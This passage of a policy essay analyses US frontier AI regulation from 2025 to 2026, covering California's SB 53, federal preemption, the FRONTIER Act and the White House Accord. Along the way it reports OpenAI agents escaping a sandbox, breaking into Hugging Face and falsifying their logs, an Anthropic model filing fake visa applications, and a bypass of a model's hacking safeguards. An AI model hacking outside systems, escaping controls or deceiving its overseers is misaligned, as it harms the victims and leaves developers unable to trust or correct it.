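| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summary to the state |
| Reportable incidents | Some without actual harm | Actual harm needed in more categories |
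| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, on advice from a state department |
| Rules made by cities and counties | Allowed | Overridden |

Anthropic supported the amended bill. It wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and that without a law developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill. They called a $1 million fine for a possible "paperwork error" excessive and asked that companies have 60 days to correct a breach before facing a penalty.

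The trade groups also complained that the bill left out smaller developers, whose models could be just as risky. About a month earlier, OpenAI had made nearly the opposite argument in a letter to Newsom, warning that early-stage companies often could not afford to comply, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Both arguments have some merit, but no revenue threshold could satisfy both. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

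This history fits the bargaining model fairly well. A serious threat of legislation produced a binding law, and the companies' voluntary frameworks shaped its contents. In the bill's findings, legislators noted that major developers already published frameworks but not all of them reported enough. The frameworks may also have prevented a stricter law, because they gave legislators an alternative to writing safety standards themselves. Newsom's veto mattered too, since Wiener knew he needed a bill the governor would sign.

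### What SB 53 makes companies do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes developers' own commitments enforceable by requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

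The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and risks from using a model inside the company. But the developer need only describe how it "approaches" each one, which leaves the content to the company. A framework under which managers call in outside evaluators only when they see a need would apparently satisfy the law, while one that promised outside evaluation before every release would create a duty to carry it out.

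A large developer must also:

- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, or earlier;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
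- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The first of these duties fills a gap in the Seoul commitments, which did not say when companies had to report on a model. A delay in reporting like Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break the law if the model were covered by SB 53.

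Under SB 53, a company can rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So in February 2026, the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework four weeks of outside testing before each release, and skipping the tests would bring in an extra $30 million in sales. If the developer sees a 50% chance of paying the maximum for one violation, its expected penalty is $500,000, which is too little to make it keep the promise. The penalty also gives it little reason to delete the promise. Companies that promise less because of SB 53 are probably more worried about an embarrassing lawsuit, or about how many violations a court would count, which the law does not specify.

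### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed it as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop models in that class from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

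OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

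Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a company might benefit from writing its framework vaguely. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the possible breach especially embarrassing because the law required so little, essentially that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The xAI investigation concerned sexual images made without people's consent, which are much easier to recognise than a missing safeguard against deception. Legislators considering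 SB 53 were told that enforcement staff might cost the state at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That minimum would pay only a few people to check the work of some of the world's richest companies.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect. On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

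The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, and two others require death or bodily injury. None of these three happened. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

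KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that this exception covered OpenAI's test, but that is not obvious from the law's text. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, and Mission Local reported that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. A prosecutor could argue that the fourth category applied, though showing a materially higher risk of catastrophe would be difficult. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but state officials could not have relied on it to do so.

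Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an interest in defending that bill, but its audits might at least have exposed weak controls earlier. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 had also limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

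State officials could still use other powers. Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These inquiries can be costly for a company even if they find no violation of an AI law.

### OpenAI's change of position and the return of audits

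On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law it had declined to support a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaching another company's security and compromising its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

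OpenAI was already paying for measures like these after the attack, so a law would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. The objection is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, but Kimura was partly thinking of a later extension to smaller ones. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, which left very little time to amend the law.

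California's legislature also returned in 2026 to independent audits, which it had removed from SB 53. It passed SB 813, which requires the state to certify, by January 2028, independent organisations that can test frontier models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). This is a smaller step than requiring companies to hire auditors, as SB 1047 would have done. But auditing rules are of little use without qualified, independent auditors. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, relied on about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and on a model from the same family as one of the attackers.

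Two other states went further than SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits. OpenAI backed both and calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard.

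The state laws had therefore changed what at least one company would accept. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a bill requiring annual audits, but by 2026 it supported a law that required them. The attack alone cannot explain the change if OpenAI was already backing the other states' laws before the summer. Once several states had passed laws, companies could no longer hope to avoid rules entirely, and their best remaining option was probably to have the same rules in every state.

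### What preemption is worth to companies

A federal law that overrode state AI laws would give companies a single set of rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". He warned that states might define AI products differently, and said that some already require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Small businesses might leave a state if compliance became too difficult.

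CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

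Real conflicts between state laws are a good reason for national rules, but the industry's examples mostly concern consumer products, and its count covers AI laws of every kind. Only a few states regulate frontier developers, and their laws are similar. California gives a company 15 days to report an incident and New York gives it 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incidents. Audits could become a heavier burden if many states each required a different one.

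Congress can also use preemption as a bargaining chip. Suppose a company expects state laws to require a protection level of 5. At the costs in the earlier invented example, complying would cost it 1.2 × 5² = 30. It would also spend 20 on duplicated paperwork that protects nobody, for a total of 50. The table shows Congress's options.

| Choice by Congress | Protection | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
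| Leave the states alone | 5 | 50 |
| Replace state laws with a federal standard that both sides prefer | 5 to 6.45 | 30 to 50 |
| Override state laws and set no standard | 0 | 0 |
| Set a federal floor of 5 and let states go further | At least 5 | At least 30 |

The company would accept any federal standard that costs it less than 50, so Congress could get more protection than the states would have required. Both sides can gain because the company no longer spends 20 on duplicated work. If Congress overrides state laws before negotiating, the company's cost is already zero, and it has no reason to agree to anything unless it fears a new federal law.

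### Attempts to override the states

The first major attempt at federal preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters put in a 2025 budget bill. It would have given companies relief from state laws without requiring them to meet a comparable federal safety standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill on 1 July 2025. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

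Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

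Pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling, though. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The new law relies on notices to consumers, and EPIC said it removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

In Utah, the White House intervened while a bill was still in the legislature. HB 286, by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It would also have protected whistleblowers, including by giving them a right to sue. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His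 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Keith reported that Fiefia withdrew it.

The administration went beyond refusing to legislate in Washington by helping to stop a state law that it could have left alone at no loss to itself. This lowered the chance of binding rules, and there is no sign that companies promised anything in return. The victory may not last, because Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

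Elsewhere, states were regulating AI more by June 2026, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the president's influence over Republican legislators does not extend to states run by Democrats, who won full control of six more states in November.

### The FRONTIER Act

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that offered companies preemption in exchange for stricter duties. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, but not state laws on how people use them.

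Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The proposal was much stricter than SB 53, at least on audits and penalties.

Two technology trade groups supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), but the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI rejected it, as did unions and safety groups. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it turned the states' minimum protections into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers warned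 that companies would use the preemption provision in court against other state laws. Fiefia later called the three years of preemption "a lifetime in AI".

Carson's objection is serious because a federal standard can become outdated, and states could not have responded until the three years were over. But the audit and transparency duties would also have expired then unless Congress renewed them. Companies would then have had a reason to accept new duties to keep preemption, so the time limit would have preserved some of the government's leverage.

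Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. It uses the same computation threshold as SB 53 and would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including work inside the company. The original Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. States would have kept their general laws and their powers over minors' safety and government purchasing.

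On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published a summary of a different approach. Section 9(b) would become *floor preemption*, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of November. One difficulty will be deciding which law is more protective if, for example, Illinois required one thorough audit a year and the federal law required two lighter ones.

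A federal floor would keep pressure on companies and let states respond to new dangers. But the industry would lose most of what it wanted from the bill, because a company could still face different, stricter rules in every state. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the original version, and it has less reason to support this one.

### Preemption without a standard

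If the federal government overrode state laws without setting its own standard, it would give up most of what it can offer companies in exchange for accepting safety rules. It could still offer public contracts or help with building data centres, and it would keep its criminal and regulatory powers. But companies can get contracts and data centres without federal help, at least to some extent, whereas only a federal law or a court can reliably free them from state rules.

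The frontier laws that states have passed so far seem unlikely to do serious damage. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish a plan and follow it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually endorsed it. Supporters of preemption could still argue that state laws might slow American developers in the race with China. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. If the laws did serious damage, removing them might be worth the lost leverage.

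The bargaining chip is still needed even though the companies now support regulation. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. They might lose interest in a demanding federal law once the state laws were gone.

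If Congress puts preemption and a national standard in the same bill, companies cannot secure preemption first and then fight the standard. Preemption could also help win Trump's signature, which Democrats will need unless they can override a veto. Trump wants a light standard and Democrats want a strict one, but he has tried for a year to limit state laws and cannot do so reliably without Congress. He would have much less reason to sign a bill that set a federal minimum and let states go further.

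## The 2026 White House Accord before and after the midterm elections

While the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws in 2026, it asked the leading developers to regulate themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contained no deadlines. The White House announced the first deadlines nine weeks later, after an election that gave Democrats both houses of Congress. The Accord is therefore a useful test of the bargaining model, because the threat of legislation changed while the text stayed the same.

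### What the companies signed

Chief executives signed for five of the companies: Amodei (Anthropic), Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. According to Hindustan Times, the guests who attended the White House meeting but did not sign included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives.

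The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems;
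3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) noted that many developers already had internal safety teams. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators earlier that month, so the Accord's third layer committed them to less than they had already promised. An outside auditor would be a bigger change for xAI, since reviewers had graded its safety framework poorly. None of the four layers requires a company to delay or withhold a dangerous model, which was the central promise at Seoul.

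The fourth layer may be the most useful. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find such warnings harder to ignore if the safety staff and the auditor also reported to directors. But the Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do when it learns of a serious problem.

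The Accord is just as vague about the auditor. The Mondaq commentary notes that the Accord sets no qualifications, independence standard or testing method for the audit, and does not require anyone to publish the results. As with an embedded evaluator, a company could choose a friendly firm and keep its findings secret without breaking its commitment. The Accord also sets no penalty for companies that break their commitments.

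The sentence that matters most for bargaining comes near the end of the Accord: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Trump signed this two weeks after dismissing any guardrail other than a strong president. The wording keeps a law possible but commits nobody to anything. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

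### The powers the administration kept

Trump had refused new legislation, but he could put pressure on AI companies in other ways, including through the executive order on early access to models that he signed on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The release to partners may come well before the public release.

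The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but backed by significant institutional machinery.

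Officials finished the detailed review framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they went over it with companies on 4 August but would not publish it. A developer that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. One critic told Newsday that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" because the government could use that discretion against companies it was in dispute with.

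The Commerce Department also tests models under agreements with developers. Its institute has completed more than 40 evaluations, many of them before release, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. The tests give officials information, but developers can withdraw from the agreements.

Export controls gave the administration far more power. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, although the directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains.

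The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

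Losing its best models overnight would cost a developer far more than the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53, so a company had good reason to cooperate with the White House even if it saw no chance of a federal law. The directive also affected Anthropic's internal use of the models, which the European Union's rules mostly do not affect.

But this kind of power makes companies safer only if they can tell what conduct will trigger it. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract, so other developers might have concluded that the best protection was to avoid quarrelling with the president, whatever the state of their safeguards. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did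 the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### When a broken promise is deception

The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had not said at that point whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later, the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the FTC also asked for marketing materials.

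Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. Suppose an AI company advertises that an independent auditor checks every model before release, and some customers subscribe partly for that reason. The company then skips the audit of its next model but leaves the advertisement up. The FTC could bring a case, even though no AI law required the audit.

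A case over the Accord would be harder to bring. A promise of "robust" controls is so vague that almost any controls might satisfy it. Breaking a promise is not always deception, so the FTC would have to show that the company misled people when it made the promise or later falsely claimed to be keeping it. A company could also argue that no customer relied on the Accord, because it is a statement to the public and the president.

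Penalties can also be slow. For a first case of deception, the FTC usually gets an order telling the company to stop, and it can seek large fines only if the company breaks that order. Facebook settled a case over its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order.

Deception law also doesn't cover a company that promises little and keeps those promises. The ban on unfair practices could help, because it covers serious harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, whatever the company promised. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when their AI causes harm, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. But he has also said that Trump sets federal AI policy, so companies may doubt that the agency would act against the president's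 wishes. State attorneys general are more independent of the White House, and eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

The companies also wanted the government's permission to work together. When Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, he wrote that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between rivals. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

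The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warned that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. By late October, private plaintiffs had already filed lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination.

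Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

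The disagreement is partly about what the companies would do together. The government has said since 2014 that rivals can generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, also offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 policy does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Lehane could therefore be right that companies may warn each other about a dangerous flaw, even if Amodei could still need permission for a joint delay.

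There is some precedent for the suspicion. According to Clubic, several European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. The Accord calls for its signatories to write safety standards together, and standards written by competitors can limit how much any of them does.

In the bargaining model, a government that has ruled out a law has to offer companies something else. The administration could have made the obvious offer of an antitrust exemption in return for demanding commitments, such as published audits. It got the Accord without granting the exemption, which suggests that the companies did not find the terms very burdensome. An exemption from the Justice Department alone would also have been worth less to companies than it seems, because private plaintiffs could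 still sue. Congress could offer more because it could protect companies from those lawsuits.

### From September to December

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reported that the Force had 120 days to assess AI's risks and recommend what the government should do. At first it had no stated role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

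At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force set up a working group to implement the Accord, led by Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The next day Clayton said that the Force had agreed on "a protocol and a path" for ensuring that the companies kept their promises, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The White House said that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

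The administration's language then became tougher. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted fake visa applications to the State Department, the Force said that reporting such incidents was not optional and that it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Officials had not said how they would monitor compliance or what sanctions companies might face, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Clayton said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

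Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats on 3 November, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress would not meet until January.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced the Accord's first dates. The table combines a summary from CNA (2026) with longer quotations from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

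| What each company would do | By | Strength of the undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" |

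This wording is the White House's description of what the companies accepted. It is weakest on the board review, where directors might have to confront management. A company whose committee had not met by the end of January could still say it had tried to comply.

The other undertakings are firmer, but some require little. By the end of December, a company needs only a plan for its technical controls, the Accord's first layer. It must also hire an auditor by then, but the first audit has no set date. The board committee could therefore meet before the auditor has examined anything, and on the same day that the minimum standards take effect. The announced terms also do not require a company to publish the audit.

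Even so, dates make the promises easier to check. It is easier to establish whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December than whether its controls are "robust", which is a matter of opinion. If the company falsely tells customers that it has hired one, the FTC or a state attorney general would have a much simpler case.

### Did the election cause the change?

The timing suggests that the midterm elections influenced what the companies would accept. They accepted no deadlines in September, when Republicans controlled Congress and Trump opposed legislation, but agreed to several a month after the election.

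The president's veto still limits the threat. If every member votes, Democrats need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. Even getting most bills through the Senate would take four Republican votes. But the election still matters. Suppose the companies had put the chance of Congress passing a frontier AI bill at 20%, and the chance of that bill getting past Trump at 20%, or 4% overall. If the election raised the first figure to 60% and left the second unchanged, the overall probability would triple to 12%. In the invented example, the most protection a company would accept rises from 2.19 to 3.79.

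Democrats could improve their odds by attaching AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants to sign. They will also have powers that he cannot veto. Franzen noted that the new majorities can investigate the administration, and committees can demand documents from companies. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, joked on election night that they would need to "plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. A committee that obtained the audit reports could question a chief executive about them in public, which gives the companies a new reason to make sure the audits are done.

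The Super Intelligence Force's timetable is a strong rival explanation, though. Its working group on the Accord began almost three weeks before the election. The Force's 120 days, counted from its creation on 4 October, end on 1 February, the day after the companies' last deadline. An official who wanted results for the final report would have chosen about the same dates whoever had won. A two-month gap between a one-page statement and its first deadlines is also fairly normal.

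The incidents also created pressure that would have existed under a Republican Congress. Anthropic's October disclosures embarrassed the administration because they involved a government website, and Clayton responded by stressing that companies had to take responsibility.

The December terms are also evidence against a large election effect. If the companies had become much more worried about a law, the model predicts that they would have accepted something demanding, such as publishing the audits or letting the government approve the auditors. Instead, they accepted dates for what they had already promised, and only an aim for the board review. They may have expected a Democratic victory since the summer, in which case the September text already reflected some of the threat, but that text was not demanding either.

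The election may have influenced the White House more than the companies. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Many of them were probably thinking of electricity bills, since local opposition to data centers was widespread. Still, an administration that wanted to avoid a law now had to show that its alternative worked, and Democrats could easily have ridiculed an Accord with no deadlines.

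The Force's timetable probably explains most of the December dates, and the election may have made both sides more eager to keep to it. If the working group's October papers already contained the two deadlines, the election did not produce them.

### Self-policing and its critics

Trump said after the signing that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The administration argues that companies know their own systems best, that the United States must not fall behind, and that existing law can deal with those who cause harm. Clayton pointed to consumer protection and product liability laws and to the Justice Department, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Zuckerberg has added that customers will not buy a dangerous product, so developers have a strong incentive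 to fix their models anyway.

Some of this is right. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden and is no ally of the administration, also argued that existing laws cover dangerous or defective products and make no exception for AI. The export directive showed that the government could act within a day when it wanted to. The companies had also paused costly work before the signing, without any federal AI law.

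Clayton's favourite comparisons, however, weaken his case. He said that the country had promoted aviation and safety at the same time, and that he had done the same for investment and investor protection as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both industries relied on statutes rather than a one-page promise. Congress passed a law in 1926 that gave federal officials the power to license pilots and certify aircraft, and the commission enforces detailed statutes.

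Finance also shows the risk of leaving auditors uninspected. Companies had long chosen and paid their own auditors when Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor had approved. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The Accord follows the earlier arrangement, in which companies choose and pay their auditors and nobody inspects those auditors.

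Democratic Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration had "resisted meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative". He welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority Clayton would have, including whether he could set safety standards or review the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. The December dates did not resolve this concern, because the Accord gives Clayton nothing to enforce. If a company misses a date, he can criticise it or ask another agency to look for a violation of some other law.

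Existing law also works better for some harms than for others. A developer can compensate a company whose computers its agents broke into, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to prevent more break-ins. But no developer could pay for the damage if its model helped someone start a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to prevent that.

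## Whether refusing domestic limits helps the United States bargain with China

If someone used an American AI model to start a pandemic, people in China would die too. Limits on either country's developers would therefore protect both countries, but each government would prefer the limits to fall on the other's developers. Trump also thinks that American limits would give China the lead. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he posted on 21 September 2026, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). Even if he is right about the race, refusing limits could be good or bad bargaining, depending largely on whether China would give anything in return for American restraint.

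### Tied hands and domestic politics

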